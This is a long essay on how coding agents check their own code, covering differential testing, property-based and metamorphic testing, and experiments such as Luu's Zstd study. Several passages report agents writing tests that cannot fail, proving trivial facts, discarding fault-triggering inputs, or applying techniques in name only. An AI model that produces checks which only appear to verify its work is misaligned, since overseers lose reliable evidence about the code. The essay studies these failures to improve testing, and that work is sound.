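Voting delivered less than half of the possible improvement. Reliability rose from 0.88 with one solution to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Asking the same model again helped least, and rewording the request made little difference. Solutions from the same model were also more alike. In C++, they scored 0.76 on a code similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for solutions from different models. If an agent writes the same code twice, comparing the two copies can't reveal any errors.

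The choice of models made a large difference. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three solutions and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 in the best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini. A project that can identify the strongest model for its task may therefore do better using that model alone than taking a vote among several. The missile experiment is consistent with this, since none of the 11 Codex versions failed on any of the million inputs.

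Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying mistake. One problem required checking whether values on a grid were connected. Its 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. Differential testing can expose a mistake like this because the programs disagree. But both programs may be wrong, and in that case an agent that changes one to match the other leaves the mistake in place.

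The 43% assumes that every test is equally likely to expose a failure. Real tests differ in difficulty, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone produces correlation. The percentages are therefore a comparison with an ideal that even careful human teams would not reach. The twelve models also do not include the largest ones available, and the researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for models. However, contest problems have unusually precise specifications. Shared misreadings may be more common on tasks like the shop's, where the specification puts a decisive definition in its last clause.

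### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Evidence from outside programming suggests that different models often make the same mistakes, and that better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

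Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead subtracted the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. They don't know why, but question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since hard questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers.

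These studies measure how often two wrong answers match, which the formula for joint failure leaves out. If two programs are both wrong on 5.5% of inputs and their answers match in 60% of those cases, comparing them misses errors on 3.3% of inputs, or a third of each program's errors. This is only an illustration, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

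For code, stronger models may even share fewer mistakes than weaker ones. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models had in common. On one problem, for example, four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions that ran out of time, and the strongest models produced none. The studies used different tasks and measures, and all predate the best current models, so they don't settle whether today's strongest agents share more mistakes or fewer.

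### Choosing a program by agreement

Agreement can also help to choose among many programs for the same task. An early method let a model's programs and tests vote for each other, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *CodeT*. It works as follows:

1. A model writes many programs for a problem and, in separate requests, many tests with expected outputs.
2. A tool runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
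3. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
4. The tool picks a program from the group with the highest score.

CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Individual tests didn't need to be reliable, because a correct program could gain support from both correct tests and other correct programs.

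The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs vary and rarely agree by chance. A shared misreading violates both assumptions. Suppose the model writes ten tests and ten programs for the shop, and six of the programs omit the discount clause. Six of the tests have no discount, so every program passes them. The other four use orders for which the two readings give different results, and three of these tests wrongly require free shipping. The six faulty programs pass nine tests and score 6 × 9 = 54. The four correct ones pass seven and score 4 × 7 = 28, so CodeT selects a faulty program.

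Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* that agreement still helps with newer models. They had seven fairly small models write ten programs for each of 438 LiveCodeBench problems. A randomly chosen program was correct 56.5% of the time. CodeT averaged 61%, and their own method reached 64.7% without any generated tests.

That method first discards programs that fail the worked examples in the problem statement. It then uses a solver that analyzes possible paths through the code to look for an input on which two programs give different outputs. On one problem, it found the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. A solver can find rare differences that might take thousands of random inputs to find, but it works within a time limit and can miss some. The method groups programs between which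 it found no difference, then chooses from the largest group.

The worked examples were important. When Cho and colleagues skipped that first step, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by 4 percentage points, and the number of cases in which the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs rose from 78 to 151. The examples are few and simple, but their answers come from the people who set the problem, so they don't depend on a model's interpretation of the problem.

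In the shop case, if the owner had also stated that a 60-euro order with 20% off costs 5 euros to ship, a tool could have used that example to discard all six faulty programs before the vote. It could not have discarded any of them using an example without a discount.

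## Can relations between outputs stand in for known answers?

An example from the shop's owner is useful because the owner knows the right fee for that order. When nobody knows the right fee, a tester can sometimes check whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. For instance, two orders for which customers pay the same amount should have the same shipping fee, whatever that fee is.

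This rule exposes the fault in the shop's program without anyone working out a fee. But somebody has to think of the rule, and an agent that overlooked the discount clause probably won't.

### Checking one output against another

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Let f be the function that a program p should compute. The relation has a source input x, a transformation t that produces a follow-up input t(x), and a condition R on the two inputs and their outputs. For the correct function, the following must hold for every valid x:

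R(x, t(x), f(x), f(t(x))).

A tool runs p on x and t(x), then checks R using p's outputs in place of f's. If R fails, p has a fault, even if nobody can tell which output is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the traditional definition, which requires at least two inputs.

The sine function satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. Suppose a program should take angles in radians but treats them as degrees. For x = 1 it returns about 0.0175, and for π − 1 it returns about 0.0374. These should be equal apart from rounding, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing that sin(1) is about 0.8415. However, a program that returns twice the sine satisfies the same relation.

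The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to generate tests, and it later became a common response to the oracle problem. According to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), testers derive relations between outputs from the algorithm's design specification and use them to check the program. If an agent derives a relation from the program's code instead, the relation may simply describe a fault in that code.

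### Generating inputs and shrinking failures

Property-based testing checks whether a program follows a general rule on many generated inputs. The tester writes the rule, called a property, and a generator that describes which inputs to try. QuickCheck made the method popular among Haskell programmers in 2000, and Hypothesis is widely used for it in Python.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a faulty sorting function. The function picks the first number in a list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the three parts together. It drops any other copies of the number it picked. The property to test is that the output is in order and contains each number as many times as the input does.

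Hypothesis generates random lists until one breaks the property, such as [7, −3, 12, 7, 40], from which the function drops a 7. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failing input by removing numbers and making the remaining ones smaller, a process called shrinking. Here it can shrink the list to [0, 0], for which the function returns [0]. A programmer can see from this that the fault involves repeated numbers.

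Metamorphic testing and property-based testing overlap, since a tester can write a metamorphic relation as a property and let Hypothesis generate the source inputs. But a metamorphic relation always compares multiple runs, while a property can concern a single output, as in Howden's check that a merged file is as long as its two inputs combined.

### Three rules for the shop

Write f(s, d) for the fee on an order with subtotal s and discount d. One plausible rule is that a larger subtotal at the same discount never raises the fee:

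if s ≤ s′, then f(s′, d) ≤ f(s, d).

The agent's faulty program satisfies this, because it charges 5 euros below a subtotal of 50 and nothing from there on. The opening rule, that orders with the same amount payable have the same fee, works better:

if s(1 − d) = s′(1 − d′), then f(s, d) = f(s′, d′).

A 60-euro order with 20% off and a 48-euro order without a discount both cost the customer 48 euros. The faulty program returns a fee of 0 for the first and 5 for the second, which breaks the rule. Someone still has to consult the specification to see which fee is right.

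This check works because the program handles undiscounted orders correctly. Comparing each discounted order with an undiscounted one for the same amount payable therefore finds the same wrong fees as checking against a correct second program would.

An agent that missed the discount clause has no reason to compare amounts payable. It might instead write the rule that a discount never changes the fee, f(s, d) = f(s, 0). The rule follows from the agent's misreading, and the faulty program satisfies it on every input. The correct program violates it, so the rule is a false oracle.

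| Program | Larger subtotal never raises the fee | Same amount payable, same fee | Discount never changes the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Agent's, which ignores discounts | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Always charges 5 euros | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Free from 40 euros payable | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Free only below 50 euros payable | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Even together, the two valid rules accept a program that always charges 5 euros and one that sets the limit at 40. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, but satisfying one doesn't prove that a program is correct.

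A few known answers can close most of that gap. Two of the agent's original tests correctly expected free shipping for (50, 0) and a 5-euro fee for (49, 0). If the fee can only be 0 or 5 euros, these tests and the two valid rules determine it for every order except those with between 49 and 50 euros payable. The amount-payable rule gives a discounted order the same fee as an undiscounted order with the same amount payable. The subtotal rule then extends free shipping to undiscounted orders above 50 euros and the 5-euro fee to those below 49.

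### Rules that wrong programs satisfy

A rule can look sensible but check very little. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the method with a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order. The function that loses repeated numbers and a function that always returns an empty list would both pass.

Models can write properties that run without errors but catch few faults. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) used mutation testing to grade properties that models wrote for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. When GPT-4o was shown two examples, the share of its outputs in which every property ran rose from about 42% to 48%, but giving models examples didn't raise the mutation score. For some contracts, every model and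 prompt produced either properties that wouldn't run or properties that detected no mutants.

One remedy is to look for incorrect programs that a rule accepts, which shows where to strengthen the rule. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a second agent write such programs. Their system, PROBE, raised mutation scores by 9.79% over earlier methods and found 45 previously unknown bugs that the libraries' developers confirmed. In the shop example, the second agent might write the program that always charges 5 euros. But the agent has to distinguish incorrect programs from correct ones. If it had also missed the discount clause, it could classify the correct program as incorrect and try to tighten the rules to reject it.

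Round-trip properties miss a different kind of mistake, one that the encoder and decoder share. They check that decoding an encoded value gives back the original, and they are popular because nobody needs to know what the encoded value should look like. Suppose the shop must export its orders with prices in cents, but the agent writes both the export and the import function with prices in euros. Every order comes back unchanged, so the test passes, but the accountant's software reads 60 euros as 60 cents.

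### Inputs that never reach the fault

A good rule also needs inputs that reveal the fault. If a program writes data in reverse, the input 1221 can't show it, because it is the same backwards. In *agentic testing*, Luu asked agents to implement the Zstd compression format. Some of them missed a reversal fault in this way, and many random inputs only exercised the code that rejects invalid data.

The shop could have that problem if customers enter discounts as codes. A generator of random strings will almost never produce a valid code, so the program will reject nearly every string and apply no discount. The amount-payable rule then holds in every test, and a report of 10,000 passing cases looks impressive even though none involved a discount.

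Jing and colleagues found related mistakes among coding agents. Hypothesis's "assume" function discards generated inputs that don't meet a condition, and agents sometimes used it to discard exactly the inputs that would have triggered the fault. In other cases, they generated numbers from too narrow a range.

### Finding bugs in code that people wrote

Model-written properties have found many real bugs in established software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. For each module, the agent:

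1. read the documentation, the code and the places that call it;
2. proposed properties that the code explicitly claims to have;
3. wrote and ran Hypothesis tests for them;
4. judged whether each failure was a bug or a mistake in the test;
5. wrote a report if it was convinced that the bug was real.

It produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval: 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting. They drew the sample from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the share among all reports may be lower. The two reviewers also often disagreed before they discussed their judgements. After the ranking was revised, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports (86%) described valid bugs. The runs cost about $10 per valid bug.

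Some of the properties were simple. Samples from one probability distribution in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, should never be negative, but rounding errors sometimes made them so. A function in a cloud computing library was supposed to split a dictionary into pieces that could be recombined into the original, but it kept returning the first piece. The developers accepted fixes for both bugs.

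Reflecting on a passing test also helped. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped an entire test in code that caught every error, so the test couldn't fail. When it removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

The false alarms often came from rules that the developers had never intended. The agent reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The agent also expected a class called LookupDict to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, as its name suggests, but its maintainer had already said it wasn't meant to.

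Models were much worse at writing properties two years earlier. Maaz and colleagues compare their results with *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), which covered 40 functions from Python libraries. In that study, 41% of the tests from the best model and prompt ran without errors and passed on the existing code, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

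These results don't carry over directly to an agent checking its own new code. NumPy's documentation, function names and calling code come from people who knew what the software should do, but the agent may have written all of these itself for the shop's function. Its description of the function might read "free shipping when the subtotal is at least 50 euros". A second agent that tests the code against this description would then derive the rule that discounts never change the fee.

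### Checking code that a model wrote

Rules can still catch an error shared by a program and its test when the model's method is wrong but its description of the goal is right. He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, give the example of splitting a number into prime factors. A model that overlooks repeated factors may write a test that expects [2, 3] for 12 instead of [2, 2, 3], and the test passes if the program makes the same mistake. But the same model may well produce the rule that the factors must multiply to 12, which doesn't depend on the faulty method and rejects [2, 3] because 2 × 3 is 6. The rule is only a partial check, since [3, 4] also multiplies to 12 and is in order, even though 4 is not prime.

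The shop's agent made a different kind of mistake. It overlooked a rule, rather than choosing a bad method for one it understood, so approaching the task differently won't supply the rule it missed.

In He and colleagues' system, one model acts as both programmer and tester. The tester writes up to five properties from the problem description and a script that generates 20 inputs. It removes properties that contradict the benchmark's public examples, then sends the programmer the shortest input on which the program violates one of the remaining properties. The programmer can try up to five times to repair the program.

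With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the system solved 74.5% of 880 LiveCodeBench problems. The model alone solved 64.4%, and the best competing repair method solved 72.5%. Among problems that the model failed at first but could solve with feedback from the hidden tests, it solved 46.6% with feedback from the public examples alone and 75.9% with properties added.

Those public examples came from the people who set the problems, so the system could use them to discard some rules that resulted from misreading a problem. An agent with no outside examples might gain less.

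Short counterexamples were more useful than long ones. The model solved 74.5% of problems when it was sent the shortest failing input, compared with 71.5% when it was sent the longest. He and colleagues suggest that long inputs overwhelm the model with irrelevant detail. Shrinking failing inputs may therefore help agents for the same reason it helps people.

*SolidCoder* (2026) also runs model-written code against properties. With GPT-4o, it improved on the previous best results by 0.6 percentage points on HumanEval and 4.3 on a set of contest problems. The largest contribution came from making the model consider edge cases before it chose an algorithm, so the properties account for only part of those gains.

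Properties can also find faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues checked programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests of two benchmarks. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a model-written property. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property.

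Some of these properties may have been wrong, so the percentages aren't exact fault rates. But 26% of the failures the researchers audited by hand exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. The researchers also had the models check one another's programs, and concluded that the rates didn't result from models favouring their own work. That is encouraging for an agent testing its own code, although benchmark problems are short and most state their requirements more clearly than the shop's specification does.

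A related method applies a metamorphic relation to the request instead of the program. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) rewords the task several times, has a model write a program for each wording, and compares the programs' outputs, which should agree if the wordings mean the same thing. On HumanEval, this detected 75% of GPT-4's wrong programs and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the correct ones. If 10 programs in 100 were wrong, the method would flag about 8 of them, along with about 8 of the 90 correct programs.

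This is similar to differential testing and also misses mistakes that all the programs share. Rewording could help the shop if one version made the discount clause more prominent. But if the model that writes the new wordings leaves out the clause, every program will contain the fault.

### Are rules easier to get right than exact outputs?

To write an exact expected output, the tester must solve the whole task for one input. A rule may require only one fact about the answer, so it should be easier to write. He et al. compared how often DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote a correct LiveCodeBench program on the first attempt with how often it wrote accurate checks for the same kind of problem.

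| Difficulty | Correct programs | Accurate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% |

The checks were much easier to get right than the programs, especially on hard problems. But a check can be accurate while covering only part of the task, whereas a program has to get everything right. The checks also led to few repairs on the hard problems, where the full system raised the share solved from 1.1% to just 2.6%.

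The comparison is also with writing programs, not with predicting outputs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that 35–51% of complete tests with expected outputs were valid for one model and benchmark, and 54–73% for another. These figures overlap with the accuracy of the checks and come from different models and tasks, so they don't show whether writing checks is easier than predicting outputs.

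Jing and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries and gave agents the documentation, which described the correct behaviour. Under open-ended instructions to write a failing test, the agents wrote tests with fixed examples. Under other instructions, they had to use Hypothesis and cover the documented rules. The researchers then examined a sample of the failures by hand:

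- With fixed examples, 59% of the failures came mostly from wrong expected values, and 32% from a few inputs that never triggered the fault.
- With properties, 31% came from discarding the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and another 31% from generating values in the wrong range.

Rules seem to reduce errors in the oracle, but finding the right inputs becomes the main difficulty. The benchmark probably exaggerates that difficulty, because the researchers chose faults that random inputs would almost never trigger.

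Switching to properties didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the faults with fixed examples and 83% with properties, while Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 50% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39% to 81%, mainly because with fixed examples it was told only to write a failing test and stopped after exposing one fault. The property instructions told it to cover the whole specification, so the study can't separate the effect of that request from that of using Hypothesis.

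The information available to the tester may matter more than whether it writes rules or examples. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), two Claude models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions that omitted some requirements. Of the 48 programs, 30 were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests, with the following results.

| What the tester received | What it wrote | Faulty programs detected |
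|---|---|---|
| Short description and advice to test edge cases | Examples | 18 of 30 |
| Short description | Properties with random inputs | 28 of 30 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | Examples | 27 of 30 |
| Full specification as a checklist | One test per requirement | 30 of 30 |

Properties did far better than examples when the tester had only the short description. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference program. Both required "IIII" to cause an error in a function that reads Roman numerals, although the specification prohibited only invalid characters. The model had made up this requirement, just as it might make up a wrong expected value.

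When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the requirements about invalid inputs from the checklist, the number of faults detected fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were still accurate, but they no longer covered the behaviour that the programs got wrong. This supports the view that an author who doesn't know a requirement is unlikely to test it, but Haeri and Ghelichi made this result more likely by choosing task descriptions with important omissions. The tester with the full specification therefore knew things that nobody had told the programmer. The shop's agent, by contrast, had been given the discount clause but overlooked it.

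In some fields, theory can supply relations between outputs that are certain to hold. When a program minimises a cost, for example, adding a restriction can never make the minimum lower. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation as a rare domain with an inexhaustible supply of such relations, while testers elsewhere usually have to guess or collect them. Even in optimisation, a violation shows only that the program conflicts with the stated assumptions about the problem, and somebody has to make sure those assumptions are right.

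No theorem determines whether a shop should subtract discounts before checking if an order qualifies for free shipping. If a separate entry in the agent's checklist defined the total as the amount after discounts, the agent could write the amount-payable rule or a test that expects 5 euros for (60, 20%). Either would fail on the faulty program.

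## Do agents apply these techniques when told to?

In most experiments so far, researchers built a system around a testing technique and had a model follow its steps. A developer is more likely to add a line to the request, such as "use property-based testing". In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment on instructions like this. None clearly beat giving no testing instruction. The agents usually applied the technique superficially, or wrote ordinary tests under its name.

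### One task under thirty conditions

Luu had agents implement the Zstd compression format in Rust, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Luu tried 26 prompts. One had no testing instruction, most of the others named a technique or a tool, and another only added "Make no mistakes". In four further conditions, the agent had access to a skill, which is a file of instructions that it can open when they seem relevant.

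Each condition had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a higher setting. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test. The prompt without a testing instruction scored well above average. Eight conditions ranked above it, but one of those was "Make no mistakes", and Luu couldn't distinguish runs with that instruction from runs with no instruction.

Chance could easily produce such differences. Suppose two prompts are equally good and half of all runs pass. With 80 runs each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

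√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.08,

so even a gap of 15 percentage points could be luck. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order. What the agents did in each condition is better evidence than how they ranked.

### What agents did with each technique

Of the 160 agents told to use differential testing, 135 did some form of it, but none built two full implementations to compare. Most of the comparisons were trivial. When a comparison might have caught a bug, the agent tended to write both versions the same way, with the same bug. The shop's agent would do this if it checked its shipping function against a second one that also used the undiscounted subtotal.

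Agents told to use mutation testing mostly wrote ordinary tests and made a few small changes to the program. They rarely introduced faults deliberately to check whether their tests would catch them.

The metamorphic relations were better. Zstd data can contain skippable frames, which a decoder must ignore, so inserting one between two other frames should not change the output. Agents checked this, and they also checked that dividing the data into blocks in a different legal way did not change the output. Both rules are correct, but the agents mostly made mistakes in other parts of the format, so faulty programs satisfied both rules.

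With QuickCheck, 63 of the 160 agents tested only one property. Agents using Hegel, a newer library for property-based testing, typically wrote one to four simple properties after a lot of ordinary testing. The Rust library proptest worked somewhat better, because shrinking a failing input sometimes helped an agent find a bug. When the prompt asked for property-based testing without naming a library, every agent chose proptest.

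Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs, often just to see whether it crashes. Most agents sent random bytes or altered valid files, and the program rejected nearly all of these early. In 10 of the 160 runs, the agent generated random inputs with a valid structure, and five of those runs found real bugs. Fuzzing could therefore find bugs in this task when an agent chose suitable inputs, though ten runs are too few for a reliable rate.

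Telling agents to use test-driven development changed their behaviour more. In this method, a programmer writes a failing test, adds the code that makes it pass, and repeats. Of the 160 agents given this instruction, 67 had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, compared with none of the 160 agents without a testing instruction. The instructed agents also wrote twice as many tests, but they did worse, both in this experiment and in a second one with the email protocol IMAP.

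Some of those tests were too easy to pass. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a table for locating them. Agents using test-driven development often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still return the right data. Yossi Kreinin, who commented on Luu's draft, suggested that a tester who hasn't yet written the code knows less about which cases will be hard. Luu thinks the cause is unclear, because agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving facts about Rust code, wrote similar tests.

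### Proofs of the wrong things

The experiment included several formal tools, such as Verus, that use mathematical reasoning to check a program, or a simplified model of it, against stated conditions. The agents mostly used these tools to prove facts that were unlikely to be false. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers were above zero and within a limit, then concluded the same thing. None of the agents using Verus verified the code that would actually run.

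With the modelling language TLA+, 159 of 160 agents built a model of some kind, but only 30 modelled the parts of Zstd that often had bugs. Luu found no case in which a TLA+ model led to a change in the Rust code. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, exposed one non-trivial bug in 160 runs.

A proof can also concern the right calculation and still miss the mistake. At one point, Zstd combines two bytes, b₁ and b₂, as

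b₁ + 256 × b₂ + 32,512.

Many agents replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR, which switches on binary digits without carrying. For b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the faulty code gives 32,512. Agents used automated solvers to prove properties of this calculation and still wrote the wrong operator. They did not prove the property that mattered, that the code matches the formula in the specification.

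### The test that could not detect a reversal

A Zstd program must reverse the order of certain bits between writing and reading them. Agents recognised this as a risk but often got the order wrong. In one run, the agent named the risk, worked out the expected behaviour separately, audited its code and wrote a relevant test. The program still had the order backwards, but it passed the test because the test's input was a palindrome.

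Suppose the data is A, B, B, A. A correct program returns A, B, B, A, and so does one that reverses the data by mistake. The expected value is right and the test compares it exactly, but the test can't detect this fault. With A, B, C, D, the faulty program would return D, C, B, A and the test would fail. Most inputs would have exposed the fault. For example, only 256 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit sequences are palindromes.

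The agent was using a short skill in which Luu asked for checks whose results would change if the code contained a likely mistake, and recommended asymmetric examples. But the agent apparently didn't work out what a faulty program would return for the input it had chosen. For the shop, doing so would mean calculating the fee with and without the discount and choosing an order where the two fees differ.

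A sound technique can therefore fail because an agent applies it superficially. Luu's scores measure the effect of naming a technique in a prompt. They don't measure how well differential testing works on Zstd, because no agent compared two complete programs. Similarly, a report that an agent "used mutation testing" is little evidence about its code unless someone checks which faults the agent planted and where.

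The evidence is also limited because it comes mainly from one task and one model family, and the informal write-up omits most of the set-up. Luu mentions that some striking early results disappeared after corrections to the experiment. Zstd has an unusually thorough specification, so the agents had less room to misread the task than the shop's agent did.

### Longer instructions

The three existing skills that Luu tested contained far more guidance than a one-line prompt, but none improved results over giving no instruction. Hegel's official skill raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, partly because the agent kept rereading more than 20,000 tokens. Another skill went unopened in 52 of 160 runs.

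Agents given a third skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored almost as well overall as agents given no instruction. That score is misleading because it includes the 16 agents that never opened the skill or opened it late, all of which passed every hidden test. The agents that the skill did influence scored below average. This doesn't prove that the skill did harm, since agents may have been less likely to consult it on easier runs.

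Luu's own skill listed only five points and scored highest of all the conditions. But agents almost never followed its advice to re-derive risky results in a fresh context, so it is hard to tell which part of the skill helped, if any did.

A larger study, *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found little benefit from skills. It tested 98 public skills on ten tasks each, running every task with and without the skill on four combinations of agent and model. One skill for test-driven development raised the average share of checks passed by 2.1 percentage points and another lowered it by 4.0, though neither change was statistically significant. Skills for the testing libraries testify and JUnit 5 produced statistically significant gains of 4.9 and 3.9 points. But only six of the 98 skills had a significant effect in either direction, and about five would be expected by chance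 at the study's significance threshold.

One larger effect came from a skill for the testing tool Vitest. Codex running GPT-5.4-mini improved by 41 points with the skill because it began to run its tests consistently. Without the skill, it installed the software needed to run the tests in only four of ten tasks and submitted untested code in the other six. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests in all ten. The other three combinations of agent and model already did this in nearly every task and did not consistently benefit. An instruction seems most useful when it adds a concrete step that the agent would otherwise skip.

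### Test-driven development in other experiments

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave a small model 100 GitHub issues with and without instructions to write tests first. The model solved 31 either way. With the instructions, the share of previously passing tests that it broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9%, but this is weak evidence of harm because four issues accounted for 683 of the 799 broken tests. On two of those issues, the agent without the instructions had submitted no change, so it could not have broken any tests.

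Adding a file that listed which existing tests to run for each part of the project reduced the share to 1.8%, but the number of issues solved fell to 29. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need a procedure. The listed tests came from the projects' developers, so the expected values didn't depend on the agent.

Writing or running more tests doesn't necessarily lead to better code. Chen and colleagues found that telling agents to write tests, or not to, didn't significantly change how many issues the agents solved. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results for project instruction files, which can lead agents to test more without solving more issues.

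Results are better when software enforces the procedure. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) first tried a prompt that asked models to formulate tests before solving LiveCodeBench problems. This prompt beat the best alternative prompt by only 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points with each of the three models. They then built a system that requires the agent to submit tests before writing the code. The system runs the tests after each revision, for up to ten rounds, and the agent may correct either the tests or the code.

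With GPT-5-mini, this system solved 78% of 455 tasks that involved completing a function in an existing project, compared with 61% for mini-SWE-agent. With the other two models, the gain was 6 to 7 points. The two systems also gave the agent different tools, so the gains may not come only from writing tests first. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports higher average accuracy on 20 web applications when a multi-agent system organised the work around tests.

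### Asking for edge cases or a review

An instruction that doesn't name a technique can help the model Luu used. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 past changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a defect that developers later fixed. Agents received only the original task. The table shows how often they completed it and, after the slash, how often they did so without introducing the defect.

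| Model | No extra instruction | Told to consider edge cases | Asked to review the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% / 18% | 83% / 32% | 70% / 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% / 25% | 75% / 33% | 68% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% / 17% | 45% / 14% | 57% / 18% |

The prompt about edge cases helped GPT-5.6 Sol substantially with little downside, but Sonnet 5 did worse with it. Reviews helped all three models avoid some later defects but also broke work on the original task. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the defect 95% of the time when Patel and colleagues described it explicitly, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

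In Luu's experiment, 152 of the 160 agents told to audit their code did so, and 151 reported an issue and changed something. They often repeated the original mistake in the audit. This condition scored best at the higher effort setting but below average at medium effort.

By contrast, a weaker model usually left its code unchanged when told to review it. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) told the model to assume its fix was wrong and to work out the correct result from the issue, not from the code's output. Between 78% and 85% of these reviews changed no code. The model solved 184 of 500 issues with the reviews, compared with 189 in a single attempt without them.

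### Direction from a person, or training

In Luu's experience, agents test reasonably well once a person has set up a suitable structure for running tests and sorting failures. The person then reviews the agent's work and corrects it with a few more sentences of instruction. For Zstd, that could mean spending a few minutes on the format and telling the agent which kinds of input to generate. Luu didn't test this approach in the experiment.

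A case from security work supports this. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the company's researchers directed a model in Codex to look for a specific class of dangerous bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. In a day, the model built test programs for a dozen entry points, prepared starting inputs and produced several findings that the company is now disclosing. The researchers estimate that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. They did not run the model without their direction for comparison, and it was examining existing code rather than code it had written.

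Luu also wonders why AI companies don't train agents to test well. Mohsin and colleagues tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for correct fixes and for tests that rejected wrong ones. The median number of assertions in its tests rose from 0 to 11, and the share of wrong fixes its tests accepted fell from 27% to 13%. The model solved 43.0% of the issues held out from training, compared with 39.6% when training rewarded only correct fixes.

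The researchers identified wrong fixes during training by running the benchmark's own tests, which the model never saw. A test the model wrote earned no credit for rejecting a fix that passed the benchmark's tests. Without that check, training could have rewarded the model for rejecting correct programs, as mutation testing does when the original program is wrong.

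## What happens when the agent can see or change the checks?

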